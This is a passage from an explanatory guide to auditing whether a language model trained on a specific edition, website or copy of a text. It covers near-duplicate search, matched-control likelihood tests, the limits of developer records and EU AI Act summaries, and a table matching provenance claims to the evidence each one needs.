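It is too late to plant anything in most disputed works, but an auditor can still look for differences between editions. For example, a publisher's annotated edition of *Pride and Prejudice* might contain 200 notes by its editor.

1. **State the claim.** "The company trained on the text of our edition" is a claim that the model's behaviour can support. "The company downloaded it from our website" needs evidence of another kind.

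2. **Count the copies.** The auditor searches open corpora for each passage, including versions with small changes. An exact search is not enough. In the Pile, Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30 percent of repeated sequences also had a near-copy with at most four tokens replaced. A passage missing from open corpora may still have copies elsewhere. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that about 61 percent of the passages its authors extracted from commercial models had no exact match in 8 trillion tokens of web text, yet 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or the pirate library LibGen. This suggests that the models learned from complete books, but not whose copies they were.

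3. **Select what only this source contains.** Austen's sentences are useless here, since every edition has them. The notes are useful, as is a misprint. For Wikipedia, the equivalent would be an error that stood in one revision for a day, and for code, a comment that exists in a single fork. Suppose 40 of the notes quote other works or have copies elsewhere, which leaves 160.

4. **Match the controls.** Each note needs a partner that the model cannot have trained on, ideally an unpublished note by the same editor. The two should be similar in length, subject and date, and their phrases should be about equally common in open corpora. Otherwise a note full of stock phrases will look like training data. Similar vocabulary alone does not make a fair match. When Shi and colleagues left out their matching, the academic papers in the training data were on average nearly nine years older and the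 StackExchange posts had roughly twice the votes, although the measured difference in vocabulary hardly changed.

5. **Run the test, then run it on an older model.** If the model predicts the published note better in 100 of the 160 pairs, the chance of a result at least this lopsided is about 0.001 when neither note has an advantage. The auditor then repeats the test on a model older than the edition. If that model also prefers about 100 of the published notes, they are simply easier to predict, and the result is no evidence of training.

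This procedure can support a claim about an edition, but its p-value is weaker evidence than a canary's, which can come close to proof. The published notes were not chosen at random, and an editor may have published the better-written ones. The older model helps reveal such a difference between published and unpublished notes but cannot rule it out.

An auditor can use frequency matching to control for how common a note's phrases are, but there is no suitable control for a whole passage with 1,000 copies on the web, because any passage that common is probably in the training data already.

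### When the source cannot be identified

Suppose a publisher's website and a pirate library offer identical files of the same book. Training on either file can produce exactly the same model, in which case no test of the model's outputs, probabilities or weights could reveal which file the developer used. If the publisher's copy has no distinguishing feature and nobody can inspect the developer's records, an audit cannot identify the source.

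### What records can settle

A developer's records can show whether a model was trained on the publisher's own copy of a text. A log of every file's address, date and fingerprint would show whether the company collected that copy. Lists of the files kept after cleaning, with the number of passes over each source, would show whether training used it and how often. Auditors would also need the records from before deduplication, because when a pipeline keeps only one of several identical pages, the final list may name a mirror site even though the company also collected the original.

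Training data records can show how many copies of a speech came from an archive, but not what those copies contributed, which depends on how the model would behave without them. Even so, Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of training data are the most reliable basis for claims about benchmarks, with statistical tests as a supplement.

The European Union requires less detail. Under its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Providers must name the main public datasets they used, say whether they used licensed or user data, and list the top 10 percent of web domains by volume of content scraped. Small companies can list fewer domains.

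Such a summary can settle whether a provider scraped a large news site or used a named dataset, but it does not list individual works or pages, or count copies. A small publisher may be missing from the list even if its text was used, because its site fell below the cutoff or the text came from a mirror. Even when a site is listed, a particular article may have been removed during cleaning.

### Matching claims to evidence

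| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| This wording was in the training data | A match in the training corpus, or a long and hard-to-guess passage that the model reproduces without help from the prompt |
| The whole book was in the training data | The developer's records, or reproduction of passages throughout the book that other works do not quote |
| Texts from this collection were in the training data | Dataset inference with private texts of the same kind, for works that few people quote |
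| This edition, or a copy of it, was in the training data | A planted string or rephrasing that passes a test against its private alternatives; for older works, more tentatively, passages found only in this edition, with matched controls |
| The developer took the text from this website | Records of collection, or a planted string that appeared only there and that no other site copied |
| The developer used this one of several identical copies | Records of collection and cleaning |
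| This source changed the model's output | Several training runs with and without all of the source's copies, leaving other copies in place |
| The model produced the output because it trained on this wording | Several training runs with and without every copy and near-copy |
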